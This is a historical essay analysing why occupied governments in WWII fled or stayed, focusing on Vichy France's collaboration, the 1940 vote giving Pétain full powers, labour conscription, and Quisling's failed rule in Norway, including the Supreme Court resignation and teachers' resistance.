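Britain did not trust the promise about the fleet. On 3 July, after the French admiral at Mers el-Kébir in Algeria refused British demands, Britain attacked his squadron and killed almost 1,300 sailors. The attack gave Pétain's supporters a ready defence against the charge that they had betrayed an ally.

### Plans, parties and people

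| Country | Fighting before surrender | Preparation for occupation | Commander's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | A few hours | No plan for exile | Obeyed the government | King and cabinet stayed |
| Netherlands | Four days | Instructions of 1937–38 | Obeyed the government | Queen and cabinet left |
| Belgium | Eighteen days | Example of 1914–18 | The king himself commanded, and surrendered | King stayed, ministers left |
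| France | Six weeks | None | Refused to capitulate | Cabinet fell; successor signed an armistice |

Roshwald gives three structural reasons why the Dutch government fled and the French government stayed. The Dutch had a plan that made exile the default, so anyone who wanted to stay had to argue against it. The Dutch cabinet represented most of the large parties, while French politics was bitterly divided. Dutch officers also accepted the constitution, whereas French generals such as Weygand believed they served the nation and not the republic, which they despised.

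This explanation fits those two countries well, but Denmark and Belgium complicate it. Denmark's leaders were also fairly united and its army obeyed them, yet they stayed. Unity and a loyal army seem to help a government carry out its decision, whether that is to flee or to stay. Quick defeat hurried the Dutch into exile but left the Danes almost no chance to leave. Belgium had a precedent and a three-party cabinet, but neither helped when the king, who commanded the army, disagreed.

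Chance mattered most in the Netherlands. If German paratroopers had captured Queen Wilhelmina on 10 May, the first day of the invasion, the government could not have taken its head of state into exile. In France, the outcome may have depended less than it seems on the personalities of Pétain and Weygand, whom Reynaud had appointed and who then defeated him. Many senior officers shared Weygand's outlook, so a different general might well have refused Reynaud too. Roshwald wonders whether a French monarch could have softened Weygand's position. That is possible, but President Lebrun supported Reynaud to no effect, and the Belgian king himself refused to leave his country.

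### Why did parliament give up its power?

The armistice did not require France to abolish its republic. Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck (2023), in *Political Dynasties in Defense of Democracy*, point out that Hitler wanted a stable France that could pay, and that a caretaker government would have been possible. Pétain's deputy, Pierre Laval, wanted an authoritarian state aligned with Germany and Italy. On 10 July, in the casino at Vichy, parliament voted by 569 to 80, with 17 abstentions, to give Pétain's government full powers and let it write a new constitution. (Lacroix and colleagues count 20 abstentions, and the French government site Chemins de mémoire, in *10 July 1940*, gives 570 votes in favour.)

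Only 669 of the 847 members took part in the vote. Some of the absent members were prisoners or could not reach Vichy, and 27 had sailed to North Africa on the liner *Massilia*, where the authorities detained them. The bill would have passed by more than two to one even if all 178 absent members had voted no.

In *Ruling Oneself Out*, the sociologist Ermakoff (2008) asks why a group would vote away its own power. He compares the July 1940 vote with that of 23 March 1933, when the German parliament gave Hitler the right to legislate without it. He finds that the usual explanations (coercion, miscalculation and ideological agreement) are each incomplete.

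Legislators at Vichy certainly faced coercion. Laval hinted at labour camps, and military police surrounded the casino. According to an article in the American quarterly VQR, he also spread a false rumour that Weygand was planning a coup, and offered Pétain as the lesser evil. But the 80 legislators who voted against Pétain faced the same pressure. In Berlin in 1933, the Social Democrats were in more danger from the Nazis than the Catholic Centre Party, yet they voted against Hitler while the Centre Party voted for him.

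Miscalculation does not explain much of the vote either. Laval had announced his intentions at meetings, and the newspaper *Le Matin* told readers to expect a real revolution. Some members may have been less well informed, since more than half of those who voted reached Vichy after 8 July and nobody received the draft until the 9th. The draft also provided for the nation to ratify the new constitution, which never happened. So members could have misjudged how long the new regime would last, but they could hardly have missed that they were ending the old one.

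Ermakoff argues that many members were undecided and wanted above all to avoid standing alone. In *Abdication and political collapse*, an essay on the website Politika, he quotes Ludwig Kaas, the Centre Party's leader, telling his colleagues in 1933 that nobody could bear the responsibility of an isolated vote. Such members take their cue from one another, so a few public commitments may set off a cascade. If nobody commits, they use private conversations or a public event that everyone has seen to guess what the group will do.

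A group's decision can depend on its first few members. Suppose ten members all dislike a bill. One will oppose it regardless, the second will if he sees one opponent, the third if he sees two, and so on. The first member speaks out, the second joins him, and eventually all ten vote no. But if the second member needs to see two opponents instead of one, nobody follows the first, and the bill passes by nine votes to one even though all ten dislike it.

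At Vichy everyone voted at once, so members had to guess beforehand how others would vote. The parties that might have organised them had collapsed. *A Positive Effect of Political Dynasties* (Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck, 2019), an earlier version of their study, mentions one very public signal, the 9 July vote on the principle of revising the constitution. Only three deputies and one senator opposed it, so at least 76 of the next day's 80 opponents had not voted against revision. A member looking for other opponents would have seen almost none. Twenty-seven members signed a declaration against dismantling the republic, but its author, Vincent Badie, was never able to read it to the assembly.

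#### Who voted no

In their 2023 article, Lacroix and colleagues matched each member's vote with his official biography. They estimated how much each characteristic changed the chance of voting no when the others stayed the same.

| Characteristic | Change in chance of voting no (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Left-wing party, compared with right-wing | +32 |
| Centre party, compared with right-wing | +14 |
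| From a pro-democratic political family, compared with no political family | +15 |
| Freemason | +12 |
| First World War veteran | +5 |
| Civil servant, compared with full-time politician | −6 (weaker evidence) |

The economists were most interested in family. They called a political family pro-democratic if its founder had opposed an earlier autocracy or supported a French republic. Paul Giacobbi and François Piétri, for example, were both Corsican lawyers from moderate parties. Giacobbi, whose father had been a senator of the republic, voted no and later joined the resistance. Piétri, whose ancestors included two senators under Napoleon III, voted yes and became Pétain's ambassador in Madrid.

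This result rests on a difference of five or six votes. Twelve of the 57 voters from pro-democratic families (21 per cent) opposed the bill, compared with 11 per cent of voters with no political family. At the lower rate, six or seven of the 57 would have opposed it. When all the other characteristics are included, the two kinds of political family no longer differ significantly.

The figures for party and Freemasonry are more useful for judging the explanations. Freemasons had more to fear than most, because Pétain's supporters were already attacking them, yet they were more likely to vote no. This is evidence against simple coercion, though Freemasons also had more to lose if the bill passed. The gap between left and right suggests that conviction mattered a lot. But most of the Socialists who voted also supported the bill, and few of them can have shared Laval's aims.

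Ermakoff's theory can account for those Socialists, but it is hard to test, because a vote cast out of caution looks the same as one cast out of conviction. The historian Wieviorka argues in *Orphans of the Republic* that most deputies made a considered decision to support Pétain. The two views are partly compatible. A Socialist deputy could have decided after careful thought that Pétain, a popular marshal already leading the beaten country, was the best leader available, and still have been relieved that nearly everyone around him was voting the same way.

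## What did Vichy France offer Germany, and what did it get?

After the armistice, Vichy and Germany each held things the other wanted. Germany had about one and a half million French prisoners and controlled the movement of goods and people across the demarcation line. Vichy had the fleet, the colonies, the unoccupied south and an administration that obeyed it. *France on Trial* (Jackson, 2023) explains that most people expected the armistice to be brief, with a peace treaty to follow once Britain gave up. When Britain fought on, Pétain's ministers had to live with the terms and looked for something to offer Germany in return for easing them.

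### Montoire

Hitler agreed to the meeting Vichy had sought because he had failed to defeat Britain from the air and now hoped to destroy its naval power in the Mediterranean. For this he needed Spain, Italy and France, whose interests clashed. Franco, whom he met on 23 October, wanted French territory in North Africa in return for joining the war, but promising it would have alienated the French.

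At Montoire, Hitler asked Pétain for military help. According to the Dutch account *Pétain houdt de boot af*, he wanted Vichy to use its African troops and its submarines against British territories and the British fleet. France would have to pay reparations, but it could share the spoils once Britain had lost. Pétain accepted collaboration in principle but avoided committing himself. He spoke of his country's exhaustion and asked for the return of prisoners.

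Hitler didn't get the French troops he wanted, and Pétain left without the agreement he sought on the prisoners. Germany gained a photograph of the two men shaking hands, which newspapers printed around the world. In his radio speech on 30 October, Pétain said that he had gone freely, without any German *Diktat*, and that history would judge him alone for the policy.

On 13 December, Pétain dismissed Laval, his deputy and chosen successor, for reasons that are still unclear. Many French people took this as a sign that Pétain disliked collaboration. Jackson doubts it, because Admiral François Darlan, who soon took over Laval's role, offered Germany even more.

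### Darlan's offer

Darlan went to see Hitler in May 1941. In *Vice Premier Darlan's Broadcast to the French People* (1941), he assured listeners that Hitler had not asked for the fleet, for any colony or for a declaration of war on Britain. He said this was because Germany thought it could finish the war alone. A country confident of winning alone had little reason to concede much in exchange for French help.

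At that moment, though, Germany wanted airfields in Syria, which France governed, to support a revolt against the British in Iraq. On 27 May, Darlan signed the Paris Protocols. According to Defense Media Network's *The Failure of Collaboration*, Germany could use airfields in Syria, the port of Bizerte in Tunisia to supply its army in Libya, and submarine facilities at Dakar in West Africa. Darlan risked war with Britain by agreeing to this. In return, Germany would release 6,800 skilled workers from the prison camps (about one prisoner in 220), cut the occupation charge by a quarter and make it easier to cross the demarcation line.

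Most of the deal came to nothing. German aircraft used the Syrian airfields, but the Iraqi revolt collapsed within days of the signing. British and Free French forces invaded Syria in June. Vichy's troops fought them but lost the territory in July. General Weygand, by then Vichy's delegate in North Africa, opposed the protocols, and Darlan asked for political concessions that Germany would not make. Vichy never ratified the protocols, and Germany never got its submarine base at Dakar. France paid the lower occupation charge only until December 1942, when Germany raised it to a new high.

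Even attempting to bargain with Germany lost Vichy American aid. According to documents published by the US State Department, the United States suspended its economic aid to French North Africa in May 1941, resumed it in June, and suspended it again in November, after Vichy had removed Weygand under German pressure.

Vichy also tried to play Italy off against Germany. *No double game but a double bind for Vichy* (Varley, 2023) describes how Laval repeatedly told Italian officials that he wanted to work with Rome to counter Berlin. In the winter of 1941–42, Darlan gave Italy military concessions he had earlier refused Germany. But Italy claimed French territory, so Vichy also turned to Berlin for protection against Rome, and it ended up facing growing demands from both.

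### Workers for prisoners

In April 1942, Germany forced Pétain to take Laval back, this time as head of government. During his first period in office, Laval had hoped for a general settlement with a victorious Germany. Now he spent most of his time haggling over German demands, above all for workers to replace the men Germany had sent to fight in the Soviet Union.

Almost 250,000 French people volunteered to work in Germany between 1940 and 1942, but departures collapsed at the end of 1941. Spina (2017), in *Working in the Enemy's Country*, attributes this largely to the workers' letters home, which described bad food, dirty camps and broken contracts. In May 1942, the Germans extended all temporary contracts indefinitely, which must have discouraged others from signing up.

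On 22 June, Laval announced an exchange called the *relève*, or relief. Germany would release one peasant prisoner of war for every three skilled workers who volunteered. In the same speech, which Pétain had approved, Laval said he wished for a German victory because without it Bolshevism would spread everywhere.

The first prisoners came home on 11 August, and Vichy staged a celebration to encourage more volunteers. Laval told a thousand of the returning prisoners at Compiègne that Hitler wanted 150,000 skilled workers and would free 50,000 prisoners in return, according to the newspaper report *War Workers for Germany*. He also said that 1.2 million prisoners were still in Germany, so the full exchange would have freed only about 4 per cent of them. Germany could also choose whom to send back. Time's *France Factories at Work* described a train bringing 452 sick and wounded prisoners into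 Paris while six trainloads of healthy workers left for Germany.

By the end of September 1942, only 17,000 skilled workers had gone to Germany, along with 32,500 others who did not count towards the exchange for prisoners. At a rate of three skilled workers per prisoner, this earned the release of fewer than 6,000 prisoners. The Auckland Star's *French Hold Back* (1942) reported that a Vichy minister had publicly reminded the French that they still had to find another 133,000 skilled workers.

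By then Vichy had already turned to compulsion. A law of 4 September 1942 allowed it to conscript workers, and a law of 16 February 1943 created the *Service du travail obligatoire* (STO), a compulsory labour service for men born between 1920 and 1922. Conscription worked far better than the exchange. Spina finds that it met 92 per cent of German labour demands before the summer of 1943, and that more than 600,000 people had gone by the summer of 1944. Bildung NS-Zwangsarbeit, a German educational website on Nazi forced labour, puts the figure at 390,000, but it counts only the STO, while Spina counts from the September law.

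Germany could have issued these orders itself, but Durand explains that Vichy preferred to pass its own laws so that every measure affecting French people would seem to have its consent. He calls the policy aberrant because Vichy rushed to meet German demands in order to look independent.

In April 1943, Sauckel, the German labour chief, made a further concession by letting prisoners of war become "free" workers. They had to stay in Germany, but some could visit home on leave if those who had gone before them came back. A document in Harvard Law School's collection of Nuremberg trial records shows that 43 of the first 1,000 failed to return. By August, 2,000 out of 8,000 had failed to return.

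Mass evasion of the draft in France also took time to develop, according to the thesis *France and its population confronted to the compulsory labor draft (1942-1945)*. Vichy had passed the draft law to preserve its authority, but the law drove young men into hiding, and many of them later joined the armed resistance.

### After the south was lost

Allied troops landed in French North Africa on 8 November 1942, and three days later the Germans crossed the demarcation line. Within weeks, Vichy had lost North Africa, its unoccupied zone and its small army. The navy scuttled its fleet at Toulon to keep it out of German hands. Pétain stayed in office, although he could have resigned or joined the Allies in Algiers.

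Pétain still had his name and an administration to offer, and in Durand's view this was why Hitler kept him. Many French people accepted German demands more readily when they came through Pétain, whereas putting the small collaborationist parties of Paris in power would have provoked more hostility. The parties were still useful to Germany as a threat, because Vichy feared they might replace it.

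Pétain's advisers made one serious attempt to change course. In July 1943, the king of Italy had dismissed Mussolini, and the new Italian government had then made terms with the Allies. The advisers hoped to do something similar by getting rid of Laval. They planned for Pétain to announce on the radio that if he died before completing the new constitution, power would return to parliament. The Germans found out, and on 12 November listeners heard an operetta instead of his speech. Two weeks later, the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, demanded that Laval stay and that committed supporters of Germany join the government. Pétain gave in, and a German diplomat moved to Vichy to watch him.

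The main beneficiary was Joseph Darnand, head of the Milice, a paramilitary force he had founded in early 1943 to fight the resistance. In January 1944 he took charge of maintaining order, and the Milice became an auxiliary police force. Pétain had kept his distance from men like Darnand in 1940, but they now served in his government during the months of the occupation's worst atrocities.

### Whose idea was collaboration?

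Robert Aron's *Histoire de Vichy* (1954) was the standard history of the regime for almost twenty years. Aron supported de Gaulle but wrote about Pétain with some sympathy, and his book heavily emphasized German pressure. It had sold 53,000 hardback copies by 1981. Horne's *The Paxton Revolution* cites a 1966 poll in which 51 per cent of the French thought Pétain had done some good and only 17 per cent thought he had done harm.

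Aron had relied mainly on transcripts of the post-war trials, in which Vichy officials were defending themselves against charges of treason and had every reason to say the Germans had forced their actions. The American historian Robert Paxton could check their claims against German records the Allies had captured. He told Dawsey in the interview *Confronting the Histories of Vichy and European Fascism* that in 1940 the Germans were preoccupied with military security and plunder and at first took little interest in French domestic policy.

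In *Vichy France* (1972), Paxton concluded that "Collaboration was a French proposal that Hitler ultimately rejected." By collaboration he meant the partnership Vichy hoped for, which would give France better terms than the armistice and a respected place in a German-led Europe. Germany took French money, workers and police help but never offered such a partnership. The German historian Eberhard Jäckel had already used German sources to show how badly France fared in the relationship, but his book attracted little notice in France.

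The record of 1940 and 1941 largely supports Paxton. Vichy sought the meeting with Hitler, and Darlan continued the policy after Laval's dismissal. Even after the German defeat at Stalingrad, Vichy's leaders kept hoping for a compromise peace that would leave Germany dominant in Europe and give France a place beside it.

But Hitler had his own reasons for wanting French help at Montoire, at least until he turned his attention to the Soviet Union, so "a French proposal" is too simple a description. It is even less accurate for the period after April 1942, when Germany forced Laval's return and set quotas for workers. Prinz (2007), in *Vor und nach Paxton*, finds that later research has largely confirmed Paxton's account but that Paxton overlooked how much pressure the Germans applied. Paxton also dated the public's break with Vichy too late. French archives that have since opened show that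 a significant minority rejected the regime before the winter of 1942–43.

### The spies Vichy arrested

Between 1940 and 1942, Vichy's counter-intelligence services arrested about 2,000 people for spying for Germany. The historian Simon Kitson documented this in *Vichy et la chasse aux espions nazis* (2005), using French files that the Germans seized in 1943 and the Soviets later took to Moscow. These arrests are the best evidence that Vichy did not simply do what Germany wanted.

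The armistice prohibited Vichy's counterespionage against Germany, so one branch of the secret service operated from Marseille disguised as a rural engineering firm. At least 80 per cent of those arrested were French, and most spied for money. German citizens had immunity, but the French could hold them for more than a year by moving them between prisons and delaying their identification. French agents often tortured suspects, and one of their chiefs later claimed about fifty secret killings. Courts also sentenced spies to death, though the number of executions is uncertain. Bowles's (2005) review of Kitson's book gives about forty in one passage and about twenty in another.

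Many of the officers involved hated the Germans and looked forward to their defeat. They sometimes passed reports on German forces to London or helped Allied agents escape. Vichy's post-war defenders cited such activity as proof that Pétain had played a double game, pretending to collaborate while secretly helping Britain.

Kitson concludes instead that these services were protecting Vichy's right to govern its own territory. They also arrested 177 British and Gaullist agents in 1941, and they removed sensitive information about Vichy from the reports they sent to London. They generally avoided the resistance inside France, which challenged Vichy's authority. A government trying to bargain with Germany also had good reason to keep its secrets from the Germans, so arresting German spies was compatible with collaboration and even supported it.

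Pétain's dealings with Britain don't suggest a secret alliance either. The day after Montoire, King George VI sent him a friendly message expressing confidence that France would not help the enemy. A press summary of a British White Paper describes Pétain's reply as brusque to the point of rudeness. The letter alone doesn't rule out a secret alliance, since its tone could have been a cover, but Varley writes that historians have since disproved the double game.

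### The National Revolution

Pétain's government wanted both to manage the occupation and to cure the weaknesses it blamed for France's defeat. It called its domestic programme for doing the latter the National Revolution. On 11 July 1940, the day after parliament granted him full powers, Pétain began issuing acts that made him nearly a dictator. His government then purged the schools, put leading politicians of the republic on trial, and promoted the family and a return to the land. It also excluded Jews from public office and many professions.

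Most of this came from the French right. Vichy's motto, "Work, Family, Fatherland", had been the slogan of a nationalist league in the 1930s, as Keene State College notes. Vichy also initiated the first laws against the Jews. Paxton found that in 1940 the Germans had no wish to make France as antisemitic as Germany. They hoped to expel German Jews to France, and stopped only when Vichy protested.

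The National Revolution gave Vichy's leaders a reason to stay in office that had nothing to do with protecting the population. They had been unable to win these changes at elections and had little reason to expect them to last if the republic returned. If they resigned, they would lose their chance to remake France. Some experts and engineers in the government had a similar motive, because they could now carry out reforms that parliament had obstructed. Prinz summarises Paxton as arguing that state collaboration became a precondition for the National Revolution.

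### The ratchet of concessions

A government intent on its own survival is easy to pressure. If Vichy's ministers wanted to stay in office more than the Germans wanted to keep them, they could not credibly threaten to resign. Paxton therefore called Vichy's sovereignty "a negotiating liability rather than a negotiating asset". He thought a German governor might have extracted less from France. Applied to the earlier example of indirect rule, this means that officials withhold less when the conqueror can threaten something they value.

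Each concession could also make the next one harder to refuse. Suppose a minister values his office and programme at 30 and can resign at no cost to himself. He will accept any German demand that costs him less than 30. After two years of concessions, his countrymen blame him for the occupation, and leaving office without German protection would cost him 40. Now he will accept demands that cost him up to 70 in order to stay. (The numbers are invented, and the argument assumes that he expects Germany to survive the war. If he expects it to lose, staying will only postpone the punishment and probably make it worse.)

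By September 1943, de Gaulle's committee in Algiers had announced that it would put Pétain and his ministers on trial. In 1939, before the war, the French ambassador André François-Poncet had warned that by offering concessions to Mussolini, France risked being eaten "like an artichoke, leaf by leaf" (quoted in Varley, *Sowing the Seeds*, 2023).

| Date | What Germany wanted | What Vichy offered or accepted | What Vichy got |
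|---|---|---|---|
| October 1940 | Help against Britain | Collaboration in principle | No firm promise |
| May 1941 | Bases in Syria and Africa | Use of the bases, mostly never delivered | Lower occupation charge until 1942; promises on prisoners and travel |
| June 1942 | 150,000 skilled workers | A call for volunteers | One prisoner for every three skilled workers |
| September 1942 – February 1943 | More workers, by force if necessary | Conscription under French law | The appearance of consent; civilian status for some prisoners |
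| January 1944 | Its supporters in the government | Darnand in charge of order | Pétain and Laval stayed in office |

The labour draft fits this explanation best. In June 1942, Laval accepted that France should supply a fixed number of workers. Too few volunteered, so he could meet the target only by force, and Vichy passed a conscription law less than eleven weeks after announcing the exchange. This was two months before the Allied landings, when Vichy still had its fleet, North Africa and the southern zone, so losing them can't explain why it gave way on conscription.

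The events of 1941 fit less well, because one concession did not automatically lead to the next. Darlan made a large offer in May, but Vichy then withheld most of it, and Germany did not respond by occupying the south. Vichy could still refuse demands that involved its empire when Germany had more urgent concerns in the Soviet Union.

The war also raised German demands regardless of what Vichy did. Germany needed far more foreign workers in 1942 than in 1940 and would have wanted them from any French government. Vichy lost the south because of the Allied landings, not because of an earlier concession. German needs therefore explain much of the timing, while the ratchet helps explain why Vichy did so much of the work itself. In Denmark, Prime Minister Erik Scavenius, whom Durand compares with Laval, resigned in August 1943, while Laval stayed for another year.

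On 20 August 1944, with the Allies approaching, German soldiers broke into Pétain's hotel in Vichy and took him to Belfort, near the German border. There he met Laval, whom the Germans had removed from Paris. The two disliked each other but agreed that, as prisoners, they would perform no more government duties. Their refusal did Germany little harm, because by then they had almost no country left to govern.

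## Why did Quisling gain so little control of Norway?

Germany kept the Paris collaborationists in reserve as a threat to Vichy, but in Norway it put the ideological collaborators in charge of the ministries. Their leader was Vidkun Quisling, a former army officer and defence minister who had founded a fascist party, the Nasjonal Samling ("National Gathering"), in 1933. The party won about 2 per cent of the vote in the 1933 and 1936 elections and never won a seat in the Storting, the Norwegian parliament. Its membership rose from fewer than 4,000 in the summer of 1940 to a peak of about 43,000 during the occupation, in a country of about three million people.

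In December 1939, Quisling went to Berlin and told German leaders that Britain was about to occupy Norway with the Norwegian government's secret consent. *Preliminary Report on Germany's Crimes Against Norway* (Palmstrøm and Torgersen, 1945), written for the Nuremberg trials, concludes that Quisling and the German navy together persuaded Hitler to attack. Hitler promised Quisling money, later fixed at £10,000 a month for three months, but did not tell him the date of the invasion.

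### Six days in April

On 9 April 1940, a Norwegian torpedo battery sank the cruiser *Blücher*, which was carrying German troops to Oslo. King Haakon VII, the cabinet and about a hundred members of parliament escaped by train. That evening, parliament met in the town of Elverum and authorised the government to act on its behalf until it could meet again.

Quisling took advantage of the government's absence to announce on the radio that his own "national government" had taken power. In *Den nasjonale regjering har overtatt makten* (1940), he blamed Britain for violating Norwegian neutrality with its minefields, and the cabinet for mobilising in response to a German offer of peaceful help. The next day the German envoy, Curt Bräuer, met the king at Elverum. According to *German Aggression*, a press report from that month in Papers Past, he said the previous morning's demands were no longer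 enough. Germany now required the king to appoint Quisling prime minister.

According to the Royal Court of Norway, Haakon told his ministers that he would not try to influence their decision but would rather abdicate than appoint Quisling. The ministers supported him. On 11 April, German aircraft bombed Elverum and Nybergsund, the village where the cabinet had met.

Palmstrøm and Torgersen believed that Germany had intended all along to make the king appoint Quisling. But Bräuer first presented his demands to the existing government and raised Quisling's name only after the broadcast, which is odd if they were right. Adding Quisling's name made the German terms much harder to accept, and Germany may well have lost a better arrangement as a result. On the evening of 9 April the Storting had chosen a delegation to negotiate, and Denmark's government had accepted German terms that same day.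 A hostile Norwegian speech, Virksomme ord's *Riksrådsforhandlingene I*, plays on the name of Quisling's party by saying that he failed for years to gather the nation and then did so within hours, against himself. That exaggerates the unity. Two months later many Norwegian politicians were ready to make terms with Germany, though even then they wanted Quisling kept out.

Quisling stepped down on 15 April, after six days in office, when the Supreme Court, with German agreement, appointed an Administrative Council to run the civil administration in the occupied areas. The Germans wanted the council to act as a rival government, but its members insisted that they were only administrators. On 24 April, Hitler appointed Josef Terboven, a Nazi party chief from Essen, as *Reichskommissar*.

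### The summer negotiations

The king and cabinet left for Britain on 7 June, and the remaining Norwegian forces capitulated. Germany now wanted a Norwegian government approved by the Storting, Norway's parliament. Terboven's officials negotiated with the Presidium, the Storting's presiding officers, about a National Council that would replace the government in exile. According to the Storting's *When dictatorship supplanted democracy*, the Presidium declared the Elverum authorisation invalid on 17 June. It was also willing to ask the king to step aside, and to have the Storting depose him if he refused.

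In the University of Oslo's *Norway 1940*, the historian Øystein Sørensen tries to explain the Presidium's decision without condemning it. France was collapsing that week. If Germany won the war, the king would never come back, and even if it lost, Norway needed the best possible terms until then. The Presidium hoped to save the country's democratic institutions from Nazi rule, so it insisted that Quisling have no power and that a more modest German office replace Terboven's. Norwegian politicians had also benefited from compromise before, when they accepted a union with Sweden in 1814 and left it peacefully in 1905.

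Haakon refused for a second time. His biographer Tor Bomann-Larsen, quoted in The Local's *King saved Norway from joining Nazis* (2013), says Haakon drafted the reply in ten minutes at Buckingham Palace. The Presidium had claimed that a king outside the country could not carry out his duties. In the full text, Virksomme ord's *Mine plikter*, Haakon answered that the constitution allowed him to be abroad for six months without the Storting's consent. He added that he would betray his duties if he accepted the decisions of a Storting that met under foreign pressure and shut out the members who were still free. Bomann-Larsen thinks Norwegians have undervalued this reply because they have forgotten how willing their elite was to cooperate.

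The talks continued despite the king's refusal, but Hitler was making them harder. Terboven wanted to send Quisling into exile, but Hitler turned him down in July, according to a timeline on the website WWII Norge. In August, Hitler met Quisling and told him to take over the government. Another speech by an opponent, Virksomme ord's *Riksrådsforhandlingene III*, describes this as a bombshell for the German leaders in Oslo, who all knew how little support Quisling had. Terboven flew to Berlin to object, and on 4 September he again advised Hitler to give Quisling no position. Quisling arrived the next day and asked for a majority of the ministers and for Terboven's removal. WWII Norge's *September 1940* reports that Terboven and Quisling would both stay and that the negotiations would continue.

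On 10 September, the members of parliament, voting in their party groups, refused to force the king to abdicate but agreed by 75 to 55 to suspend him until a peace settlement. The reference site Archontology points out that the vote was only advisory, that about twenty members from the north were absent, and that 75 of 130 votes fell short of the two-thirds majority needed for a constitutional change. The two sides then argued over the wording. According to Virksomme ord's *Riksrådsforhandlingene V*, the Germans wanted the king to forfeit the throne for himself and his family, while the Norwegians who favoured a deal would say only that he was stepping back until peace was made. The Germans also kept demanding more seats on the council for Quisling's party, and the talks broke down.

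Germany had come close to getting a governing council that could show judges, teachers and policemen a mandate from parliament. It lost this partly because it favoured Quisling's party, which had never won a seat. The council might not have been very obedient, however, since its supporters wanted it as a barrier against Nazi rule and might have refused many German demands once in office.

### The Supreme Court resigns

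On 25 September, Terboven declared the king deposed, banned every party except the Nasjonal Samling and appointed thirteen ministers. The Storting counts nine of them as party members, and Palmstrøm and Torgersen count ten. Quisling was not one of the ministers, and none of the thirteen ranked above the others.

These ministers saved the Germans some routine work. Terboven's decrees fill barely 200 pages, as Palmstrøm and Torgersen note, while those of the ministers and Quisling fill more than 3,500. But getting people to follow them was harder, and the first serious refusal came from the country's highest judges.

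On 14 November, the new minister of justice, Sverre Riisnæs, gave himself the power to extend the terms of lay judges and appoint new ones. The Supreme Court protested to him and to Terboven that this violated the international law of occupation, and that the court had the right to review such measures. Riisnæs responded on 6 December by lowering the retirement age for judges from seventy to sixty-five and giving himself the power to make exceptions. He could now remove older judges he distrusted and keep those he trusted. Terboven wrote that Norwegian courts had no right to review the occupation authorities' laws.

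The judges first asked Riisnæs to withdraw the retirement rule. Three days later, on 12 December, all of them resigned. Riisnæs dismissed the eight who were over sixty-five and summoned the other ten one by one, but none of them changed their minds. More than eighteen people probably turned him down before he found eight replacements, and the court reopened with them in January 1941. Fifteen people served on it during the occupation, and all but one belonged to the party or soon joined.

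The resignation did a lot to make the regime look illegitimate, but it did not stop the courts. Because there were only eighteen judges, they could easily resign together, but a minister with a small party behind him could also just about replace them. The outgoing chief justice, Paal Berg, told the lower judges to stay at their posts, and nearly all of them did. Lawyers talked of a boycott, yet within a few months they were appearing before the new judges. The court received 348 new cases in 1939, 276 in 1941 and 304 in 1942. In January 1942 it also advised Quisling that it saw no decisive constitutional objection to his forming a national government.

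### The teachers refuse

Quisling became minister-president on 1 February 1942. Terboven kept supreme authority, so the title gave Quisling little power over the Germans. But he used it to start building a corporate state on Mussolini's model, in which everyone would belong to a compulsory organisation for their occupation, under party control. He began with a decree that made all teachers members of a new association under the head of the Hird, the party's paramilitary wing. Children between ten and eighteen had to join a party youth movement.

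Sharp reconstructed what happened next in *Tyranny Could Not Quell Them*, a pamphlet for a pacifist weekly, with the help of Haakon Holmboe, a teacher in Hamar. An underground group had already told teachers to refuse to join the party, teach its propaganda, take orders from outside the school authorities or work with its youth movement. Resistance leaders met in Oslo on 11 and 12 February and drafted a short declaration. Holmboe received it in a matchbox from a friend at the railway station, without learning who had written it.

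Each teacher was to copy out the declaration, sign it and post it to the education department on 20 February. Because they all had the same text and date, each teacher could expect others to act too, unlike the undecided members of parliament at Vichy. Even so, a nervous teacher in the mountains telephoned Holmboe before posting his letter, to check that the others were taking part.

Sharp estimates that between 8,000 and 10,000 of 12,000 teachers refused to join. BarentsObserver's *70 years anniversary for teachers' resistance* gives 12,000 out of 14,000. So between two thirds and six sevenths of teachers refused.

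The government announced that it would treat the letters as resignations. It also closed the schools for a month, claiming a lack of fuel, although forests covered much of the country. The closure spread the news, which the official papers had not printed, and tens of thousands of parents wrote letters of protest. A deadline of 15 March, with threats to jobs, pay and pensions, passed without effect.

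From 20 March, the police arrested about 1,000 teachers, all of them men. (Palmstrøm and Torgersen put the figure at 1,300.) The Germans held 687 of them in a camp at Jørstadmoen, near Lillehammer, where guards kept them hungry and made them crawl through deep snow. Only 32 gave in. In April, the Germans sent 499 north in cattle trucks and then on a steamer built for a hundred passengers. After thirteen days at sea they reached Kirkenes, inside the Arctic Circle, where they unloaded supplies for the German army. Another 147 arrived in May.

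Most schools reopened on 8 April, and the government declared that anyone who came to work would count as a member of the association. The teachers came to work and told their classes that they were not members. On 25 April, the education department sent out a circular that in effect suspended the association's activities. A month later, Quisling went to a school at Stabekk, outside Oslo, and shouted at the staff, "You teachers have destroyed everything for me!" The last large group of prisoners reached home in November, and most had signed nothing. According to Sharp, Hitler eventually ordered Quisling to abandon the corporate state.

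#### Why did the government give way?

Quisling could not dismiss the teachers without closing the schools, because his party had struggled to find even eight judges and could not supply 8,000 teachers. Arresting roughly one teacher in ten did not persuade the rest to comply either, partly because the resistance made sure that the prisoners' families still received the equivalent of their salaries. The prisoners also became more popular the longer they stayed in the Arctic.

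The Germans also had little reason to support him to the end. In August 1942, the Gisborne Herald's *Release in Norway* (1942) passed on a report that most of the teachers were free. It attributed this to the German military, which feared an Allied invasion and did not want unrest in Norway. The report was premature, as most of the men were still at Kirkenes, but the motive is plausible because the corporate state was Quisling's project and the German army cared more about keeping the country quiet.

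Harsher treatment might still have worked. Holmboe did not know what the prisoners would have done if the camp regime had lasted a few more days, or if the Germans had shot ten of them. He also doubted that the teachers could have won without feeling that someone outside was fighting the war for them.

Norwegians were much more willing to refuse Quisling than to refuse Germany. Sharp mentions that the Germans had no difficulty finding Norwegian labourers, even to build military installations. The policeman who arrested Holmboe was an ordinary officer who did not belong to Quisling's party, and he politely waited an hour while Holmboe got ready. Norwegian police also helped arrest the country's Jews that autumn. Quisling's failure with the teachers ruined his own programme, but Germany still got much of what it needed from Norway.

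### What is a leader without a following worth?

In the earlier example of indirect rule, the conqueror kept 40 of the province's 100 by governing directly, or 60 through a reluctant local government that withheld 30. If he instead appoints a believer who withholds nothing, but people follow only half of this man's orders, the province yields 50. Supervision takes 10 as before, and protecting the new leader and his party takes another 10. The conqueror keeps 30, less than the 40 he would keep by governing directly.

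Guarding members of Quisling's party from harassment took up an important part of police work in Norway. Quisling also could not bargain with the Germans. His resignation would not have threatened Terboven, who had been trying to get rid of him since 1940. He depended on German protection until the liberation, after which a Norwegian court sentenced him to death.

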